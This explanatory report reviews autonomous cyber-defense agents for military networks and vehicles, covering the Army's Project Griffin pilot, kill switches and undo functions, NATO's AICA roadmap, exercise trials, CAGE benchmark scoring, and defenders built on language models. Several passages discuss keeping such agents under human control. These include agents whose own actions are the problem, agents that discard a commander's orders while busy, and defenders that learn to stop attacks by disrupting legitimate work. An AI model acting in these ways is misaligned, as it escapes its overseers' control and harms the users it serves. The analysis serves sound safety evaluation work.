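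Stopping an agent with a kill switch can leave its work half done. For example, if an agent has isolated the battle management system to clean it, and someone presses the switch a minute before the agent would have reconnected it, the system stays isolated. Limiting the agent to atomic actions doesn't prevent this, because isolating the system is itself a complete action. The switch should therefore trigger a short, tested procedure that returns systems to a safe condition, and this procedure must run outside the agent in case the agent is the problem. A remote switch also needs a way to handle shutdown orders that the agent can't verify.

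Undoing an action can cause problems if later actions depended on it. An agent might block a port, move a service to another port and then update five programs to use the new one. If an operator reverses only the move, the five programs will look for the service in the wrong place. The undo function would need a record of which changes depend on each other so that it could reverse them in the right order. The audit trail could provide this if it recorded why the agent made each change as well as when.

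The Army received 108 submissions and narrowed them to 10 companies. On 16 October 2026, it announced that it had chosen two, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The awards pay for development, so the kill switch and the other controls are still requirements, and no one has shown that they work.

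The Army also hasn't settled which actions it will allow the agent to take. According to The Vanguard USA, Eubank said shortly before the awards that the question was whether "we as humans" are ready to let the agent act. Pugh says the Army's existing monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 percent. That figure alone is a poor basis for automatic action, because it doesn't measure how many harmless events also set off an alarm.

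### Which controls need a working link

Griffin will defend a staffed network, where a person can usually reach the switch. The table assesses how Griffin's controls and the AICA's would work on a vehicle that has lost contact.

| Control | Without a link to the outside |
|---|---|
| Rules of engagement and a fixed repertoire | Still apply, but a remote commander can't change them |
| Qualification or certification before the mission | Still applies, unless the agent has learned since then |
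| Approval of an action | Only from someone on board |
| Observing and directing the agent | Only by someone on board |
| Kill switch | Works only if there is one on board or the agent's permission expires |
| Undo function | Works if the crew or a separate program can trigger it and the necessary backups are on board |
| Data on trustworthiness | Available only to someone on board |
| Audit trail | The agent can keep recording, but reviewers must wait for contact or the vehicle's return |

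A crew can therefore preserve much human control, for instance by pressing the switch when a display goes blank. But in the group's flowchart, the agent sends its query only to the command node. Adding the crew as the next point of contact would be an easy improvement on crewed vehicles. An unmanned aircraft has no crew, so if it loses contact, the only limits on its agent until it lands or reconnects are those that people built in or loaded before takeoff.

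## What prototypes, exercises and simulations have shown

The 2019 report by Kott and colleagues ends with a three-phase roadmap, with a test at the end of each phase. The roadmap is useful for judging the work that followed.

| Phase | Estimated length | Work | Closing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 years | Planning from stored knowledge, carrying out actions, some resilience under attack, fitting the agent onto a small computing device | Compare the agent's plans for repairing a compromise with those of experienced human defenders |
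| 2 | About 3 years | Adaptive learning, a structured world model, several goals that may conflict | After the malware's behavior changes significantly, the agent restores acceptable performance within a few attempts at learning |
| 3 | About 3–4 years | Collaboration among agents, interaction with people, stealth, trustworthiness | Several agents resolve a compromise that no single agent could handle |

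If work had started when the report came out in September 2019, phase 1 would have ended in 2021, phase 2 in 2024 and phase 3 in 2027 or 2028. Kott and colleagues thought the necessary techniques were not far beyond the research of the time, but called the challenges as a whole "very substantial".

None of the three tests requires an agent to operate without contact with its commander, hide from malware or survive an attack on itself, and none counts damage to friendly systems.

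### AICAproto21

The first prototype, AICAproto21, dates from 2021, the year phase 1 would have ended. An international working group built it from open-source components in containers, which was the quickest way to get a working prototype and left room for later additions. In a self-contained demonstration, the prototype received an indication of an attack and responded with a defensive action. The group covered few scenarios because it spent most of its effort on the framework.

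The builders left knowledge representation and automated reasoning to future work. An AICA needs both to construct a planning tree, so the prototype could carry out a response but had little ability to plan one. A fixed rule linking an alert to an action could have produced the same result. The demonstration therefore doesn't show any advantage over simpler software, and it was too narrow to provide evidence about whether an agent could cope with lost contact, stay hidden, survive or avoid collateral damage.

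The prototype's container approach was easy to scale and would probably work on different kinds of computer, but connecting the framework to many external systems in a general way proved difficult. This is a serious problem for an architecture meant to suit many nations' equipment. Because running several containers puts a heavy load on a small host, the builders also asked whether a single program written from scratch would save enough computing power to justify the extra work.

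### The trial at Cyber Coalition 2022

In November 2022, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory took part in NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise in Estonia. Argonne is a US Department of Energy laboratory whose staff also worked on AICAproto21. Six teams each had to set up computer services for an imaginary military base, respond to requests from the organizers and monitor a simulated power microgrid. If a team's power failed for more than 10 minutes, critical systems could go offline. The teams worked remotely from several countries, didn't know the networks beforehand, and attacked one another while defending themselves.

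In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023) gave the agent to three of six teams, chosen at random. The agent collected data, built a graph linking attack patterns, network traffic and target systems, and advised its users on what to do next. The researchers compared the teams by total system uptime and by the teams' own reports.

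According to Argonne, all six teams kept their grids online, including those without the agent, so the result is weak evidence that the agent helped. Finer differences in uptime would be hard to interpret with so few teams. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six, so even a useless agent would have a 1 in 20 chance of ending up with the three best teams. Even the most favorable ranking would therefore barely have met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The self-reports are also less reliable because the teams knew whether they had the agent.

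The trial's main strength was that the agent faced human opponents who were trying to win and could change their methods. But the agent mostly advised human operators, so the trial did not test whether it could defend a network alone. Blakely and colleagues concluded that both the agent's automated responses and its interaction with operators needed further development. The teams depended on working remote connections, whereas the AICA is intended for situations where it can't rely on them. A harmful response by the agent could have reduced uptime, but total uptime doesn't show whether the agent or a rival team caused the damage. The trial did not measure the agent's stealth or its own survival.

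### Machine plans and human plans

A later study, *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* (Sarjakivi, February 2026), comes closer to the test that ends phase 1. It compared an AI agent's plans with those of 17 human teams at Locked Shields 2025, a large NATO cyber defense exercise. All the teams had received the same scenario and operation order, which makes the comparison fairer. The study covered two decisions: which assets to defend first and how to divide the available resources among them.

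Sarjakivi found that AI can greatly speed up this planning if its designers give it a suitable structure and the right information, but that people still need to work with it in a complex operation. The roadmap's test is harder because it concerns plans to repair a particular compromise, where the agent has to work out what the malware has done and what a repair might break. Sarjakivi's study compared plans, not their execution, so it also does not show how such an agent would perform if its link were jammed or it came under attack.

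Other NATO research has moved toward the collaboration planned for phase 3. *Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents for NATO* describes two complementary kinds of agent for Protected Core Networking, a design in which nations connect their separate user networks through a shared, protected transport network. One kind monitors and changes the physical links and traffic routing in a nation's part of the protected core. The other handles connections and applications in the user networks. The paper also analyzes how someone could misuse the agents. This division of work resembles the society of specialized agents in the AICA architecture, and both designs are weaker if the specialists can't reach each other.

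### A vehicle that repairs itself

The US Army Research Laboratory's experiments are closer to the platform the NATO group had in mind. They concern *bonware*, a term modeled on "malware" for all the physical and software features that help a vehicle resist and recover from an attack. An AICA would be part of a vehicle's bonware, as would a cooling system that keeps the engine from overheating quickly when malware falsifies the temperature readings.

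In *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023) connected real vehicle control units from a Toyota security test kit to a simulated light military vehicle in a game engine. An automated driver drives the vehicle along a 151-kilometer course with main roads, hills and off-road stretches. If an attack changes what a control unit does, the simulated vehicle moves differently. Researchers can repeat an attack many times without the expense of a real vehicle.

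In their case study, malware prevents the fan controller from switching off the engine's cooling fan. The fan uses about 50 horsepower and reduces the torque available to the wheels by about a quarter. The bonware detects an abnormal coolant temperature, waits to check that it persists, and then reinstalls the controller's firmware (its built-in software). The controller is offline for 20 seconds during the reinstallation.

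Ellis and colleagues started the attack 283 seconds into the first of two 800-second scenarios. Fuel efficiency began to drop 24 seconds later and, over the affected period, was 10.76 percent lower than without an attack. In the second scenario, they started the attack at 619 seconds. Fuel efficiency began to drop 50 seconds later and was 11.42 percent lower over the affected period.

These figures measure how much harm the attack did despite the recovery. To measure how much harm the bonware prevented, the researchers would also need a run in which the fan stayed on until the end. They used no real malware, and the fan controller was a simulated unit added to the Toyota kit. The case study is best read as a trial of the measuring method, as Ellis and colleagues present it.

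The experiment is still relevant to situations where contact is lost, because the vehicle recovered without outside help. It also shows how a correct repair can do harm. A vehicle can go without its fan controller for 20 seconds, but at 60 kilometers per hour it travels about 330 meters in that time, so the same repair to the steering controller could cause a crash. The simulated malware didn't look for the bonware or try to disable it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonware could avoid detection or survive an attack.

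### Why repair alone may not restore full function

A companion paper provides the mathematics. Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, describe how a vehicle's level of function, *F*, changes while malware and bonware are both active. If *N* is the normal level, *M* the strength of the malware and *B* the strength of the bonware, then:

rate of change of F = B × (N − F) − M × F

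The bonware restores a share of what is missing, and the malware destroys a share of what is left. Function stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at:

F = N × B ÷ (M + B)

In an invented example, *M* is 0.02 per second and *B* is 0.08, so function settles at 0.08 ÷ 0.10, or 80 percent of normal. At that point the malware destroys 1.6 percent of normal function per second (0.02 × 80) and the bonware restores 1.6 percent (0.08 × 20). A vehicle that starts at full function drops to about 87 percent after 10 seconds and 81 percent after 30. Without bonware, it would drop to 55 percent after 30 seconds and keep falling toward zero.

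Stronger bonware has diminishing returns. Doubling *B* to 0.16 raises the final level of function from 80 to 89 percent, and reaching 95 percent would require a *B* of 0.38, or 19 times *M*. Function returns fully to normal only if *M* falls to zero, so an agent that repairs the damage but leaves the malware in place can't fully restore the vehicle. This supports the NATO group's insistence that an AICA must defeat the malware as well as detect it.

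Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove also fit the model to a made-up but typical attack. For the first 69.5 seconds, *M* is about 0.025 and *B* about 0.005. Function drops to 27 percent in that time and would eventually settle at 17 percent if those values held. *M* then falls to about 0.005 and *B* rises to about 0.088, which gives a final level of 95 percent. Engineers could fit the model to a recorded attack in the same way to estimate *M* and *B*. Those values would be more informative than average function over a mission, because weak malware and strong bonware could produce the same average.

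In a second version of the model, malware and bonware succeed at random moments and by random amounts. The average of many runs approaches the smooth curve, but individual runs jump above and below it. A commander sends a vehicle on one mission at a time, so the lowest level it is likely to reach may matter more than the average.

Both versions assume that bonware never does harm. Adding the agent's own mistakes to *M* would relax this assumption. If they add 0.01 in the invented example, function settles at 73 percent instead of 80. On a vehicle that never had malware, the same mistakes would lower function from 100 to 89 percent. The model could therefore represent collateral damage, but someone would first have to measure it. *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023) extends the mathematics but still covers a single vehicle, and leaves open how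 an attack on one vehicle affects others that exchange information with it.

### The CAGE challenges

Most tests of learning defenders take place in simulated computer networks. The best-known are the CAGE challenges, which run on CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the organizers originally aimed to compare different classes of algorithm under one evaluation procedure. Early challenges had a single defender, while the fourth, CAGE 4, has a team of defenders on an enterprise network and a scripted attacker that moves in stages from scanning to sabotage.

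A defender in CAGE 4 loses points when simulated users can't do their work or reach a service, and when the attacker's sabotage succeeds. Scores are therefore negative, and those closer to zero are better. Two defenders with public code, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have become the standard for comparison. KEEP treats the network as a graph of linked items such as files, computers and ports, according to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*. H-MARL Expert uses a hierarchy of learned policies.

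In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reran both defenders and obtained scores close to the published ones. They then changed only the attacker. The new attacker has the same actions as the standard one but takes over computers faster, returns more often to those it controls, and spends more of its time on sabotage. For example, after entering a computer, it has a 90 percent chance of trying to gain full control, compared with 50 percent for the standard attacker.

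| Defender | Published score | Standard attacker, 100 episodes | Sabotage-focused attacker, 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −187.32 | −1,115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −136.43 | −842.76 |

Both defenders lost about six times as many points to the new attacker, even though it used no new techniques. A good score against one attacker is therefore poor evidence of safety against another. Phase 2 of the NATO roadmap ends with a test of this kind of change, except that the agent may learn from a few attempts. Rice and colleagues didn't retrain the defenders, so the result doesn't show whether they could recover.

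*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) uses the older CAGE 2 and varies more of these conditions. Its network generator changes the size of subnets (sections of a network) and the importance of different goals. A larger network contains more critical computers, which makes lasting damage more likely. Some of the attackers move through the network at random, while others know the layout in advance and go straight for the systems whose confidentiality, integrity or availability matters most. This design is a useful step toward phase 2, which also calls for agents that can handle conflicting goals.

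### What a CAGE score measures

Rice and colleagues also found that a score can change a great deal without any change in the defense. A defender's action can last several steps, and the simulator discards any new order that arrives in the meantime without reporting an error. It still deducts one point if the discarded order was a Restore, which resets a computer to a clean state. When the researchers switched off the check that keeps H-MARL from sending orders to busy agents, its score fell by 145.98 points per episode, even though the simulator carried out the same actions as before.

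These penalties also affect comparisons between defenders. H-MARL led KEEP by 50.89 points, and 40.3 of those came from the penalty for Restores. Resetting a computer can interrupt people's work, so a penalty for it is reasonable. However, the penalty also applies to discarded Restores, which interrupt nobody, and this makes it a poor measure of collateral damage.

Rice and colleagues built a scripted supervisor that intervenes in the defenders' decisions. Against the sabotage-focused attacker, holding each intervention until the agent was free, instead of discarding it when the agent was busy, improved the score by 172.7 points with KEEP and 316.3 with H-MARL. An AICA that discarded its human commander's orders while busy would be hard to control even over a perfect link. It should store those orders and tell the commander that they are waiting.

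Chance makes small differences in score almost meaningless. Two identical copies of a defender can differ by up to 14.9 points on the same 100 episodes, while first and second place on the official leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart. Retraining an agent changes its score even more. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a corrected version of its training program, the final scores ranged from about −317 to −190. An authority that certified one trained agent could not assume that another trained with the same program was equally good.

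The study also compares KEEP, a learned defender, with a defender that follows hand-written rules, a comparison needed to assess the case for an AICA. By KEEP's own criterion for a correct Restore, KEEP was right 45.6 percent of the time and the rules 65.2 percent. The rules also recovered more computers. When they sent orders without waiting for the agents to be free, they scored 332.97 points worse than KEEP, almost entirely because of the penalty for Restores. When they waited, there was no clear difference in score. The comparison covers only one set of rules in one simulator, but it does not support the idea that learning is automatically better.

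CAGE 4 includes some of the difficulties an AICA would face. The defenders act without human approval, have limited communication and see only part of the network. The score also takes disruption to users into account. The attacker sometimes checks for decoys, but it has no action for finding or disabling a defender, so the defenders' stealth and self-preservation can't affect the score.

Rice and colleagues know of no deployed defensive system whose responses come from reinforcement learning, although companies already use fixed playbooks that isolate or reset computers automatically. An earlier CSET study, *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, found no autonomous cyber defense system in operational use.

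### Language models in control

Newer defenders use language models that need no training on the network they protect. In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) tested six such models in Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 computers. A planner chooses which subnet to defend for the next five steps. An executor then decides at each step whether to place a decoy there, isolate a computer or do nothing. A scripted attacker tries to reach a server and shut down its service.

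The researchers compared three arrangements: a planner and an executor both trained by reinforcement learning, a language model as planner with the trained executor, and a language model in both roles. They retrained the first arrangement for each network but left the language models unchanged. The table gives the percentage of steps in which the attacker disrupted the service. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

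| Planner and executor | 15 computers | 100 computers | 1,010 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained by reinforcement learning | 1.22 | 5.10 | 15.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B as planner, trained executor | 16.45 | 3.20 | 9.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B in both roles | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Trendyol-70B in both roles | 0.05 | 2.80 | 11.60 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B in both roles | 0.15 | 3.20 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B in both roles | 4.45 | 5.75 | 14.10 |

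Llama-3.3-70B did very well in both roles, but using it only as the planner made the defense of the smallest network much worse. On the largest network, three language models of quite different sizes got the same results as planners to two decimal places. The choice of subnet apparently made little difference there, and most of the improvement came from better decisions about individual computers.

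Models trained in cybersecurity didn't always do well. Trendyol-70B failed on the largest network, and Foundation-Sec-8B did worst on the medium one. The tests ran on a data-center graphics processor. In a vehicle, Foundation-Sec-8B would be more practical, because a 70-billion-parameter model takes up at least 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. A buyer would have to test a small model on each size of network, because a good result on one size doesn't predict a good result on another.

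The results also do not show how much unnecessary disruption each defender caused, which matters for an AICA. The simulator's reward subtracts 10 points for unnecessary disruption such as isolating a healthy computer, and the reinforcement-learning defender trained with that penalty. However, the three published measures cover only the attacker's new footholds, its successful disruptions, and the steps in which it failed or ran into a decoy, so a defender that isolated half the network could do well on all three. Without a count of the healthy computers each defender isolated, it is unclear how much of the language models' advantage comes from better judgment and how much from a greater tendency to disconnect computers.

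The perfect score on the largest network also comes from only 20 episodes with one random seed. If the episodes were independent, an attacker with a 14 percent chance of success in each would still fail in all 20 about 5 percent of the time. The attacker followed a fixed sequence of steps and never tried to find, deceive or disable the language model. Doppalapudi and colleagues list more seeds, new network layouts and other attacker strategies as future work.

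### From simulation to real networks

A defender that performs well in a simulator may fail on an actual network. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) attributes part of this gap to differences in the network and its computers, and to differences in how users and attackers behave. Virtual machines that run real software can largely remove the differences in the network and computers. Differences in behavior are harder to remove, and they directly affect collateral damage. In a simulation without ordinary users, a defender is not penalized for blocking legitimate traffic, so it may learn to stop attacks by disrupting normal work. For an AICA, the users would include the crew and the vehicle's other systems, and realistic data on how a crew uses its equipment in combat would be hard to obtain.

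The available figures suggest that the gap is large. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which defenders' success rates were as low as 66 percent after they moved from simulation to emulation, a test network that runs real software. Attack agents have similar trouble even between simulators. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) reports one test in which an agent won 99.1 percent of the time in the simulator where it had trained but only 47.4 percent in another.

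*FOE-Dreamer* trains the defender in an emulated network from the start, which avoids the move from a simulator. Real software responds much more slowly than a simulator, so the defender uses the emulated network mainly to collect data. It learns a model of the network's behavior from that data, then does most of its practice on sequences the model generates. This resembles the AICA's plan to predict future states and has the same weakness. If the learned model is wrong about a rare event, the defender practices the wrong response.

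Even the emulated network has no real attackers or users, but it does simulate user activity and supplies new data at intervals of less than 10 seconds. An AICA that had to stay hidden might not be able to observe its computers that regularly, because the NATO group wanted a stealthy agent to read its sensors only on demand.

Another approach is to train in simulation and then test on a network built for exercises, called a cyber range. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), researchers describe the network in a modeling language, train the defender in a simulator based on that description, and then place the defender on the range with attackers and harmless users. A translation program converts events on the range into the terms the defender learned, and converts its decisions back into commands. A mistake in this program could turn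 a correct decision into a harmful command. The researchers built only one network on the range, so the test can show that a defender copes with one unfamiliar network but not how it would do across many. They note that most other studies evaluate the defender only in a simulator.

According to *ARENA* (2026), an agent that learned to read security data in one format can miss the same attack when the data is in another format. This is a particular risk for NATO because its members use different vehicles and record different data. An agent that passed its tests on one nation's vehicle might miss the same malware on another's.

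*ARENA* proposes varying the attacker, the network, the agent's software and the rules separately, so that testers can find the cause of a failure. It sorts failures into four types: the data arrives in a new format, the agent loses track of which computer or account a record refers to, it runs out of permitted queries, or it misreads the policy it is supposed to follow. For an AICA, that policy would include the rules of engagement, so an agent could correctly detect malware on an ally's vehicle but still delete something that the ally's rules protect.
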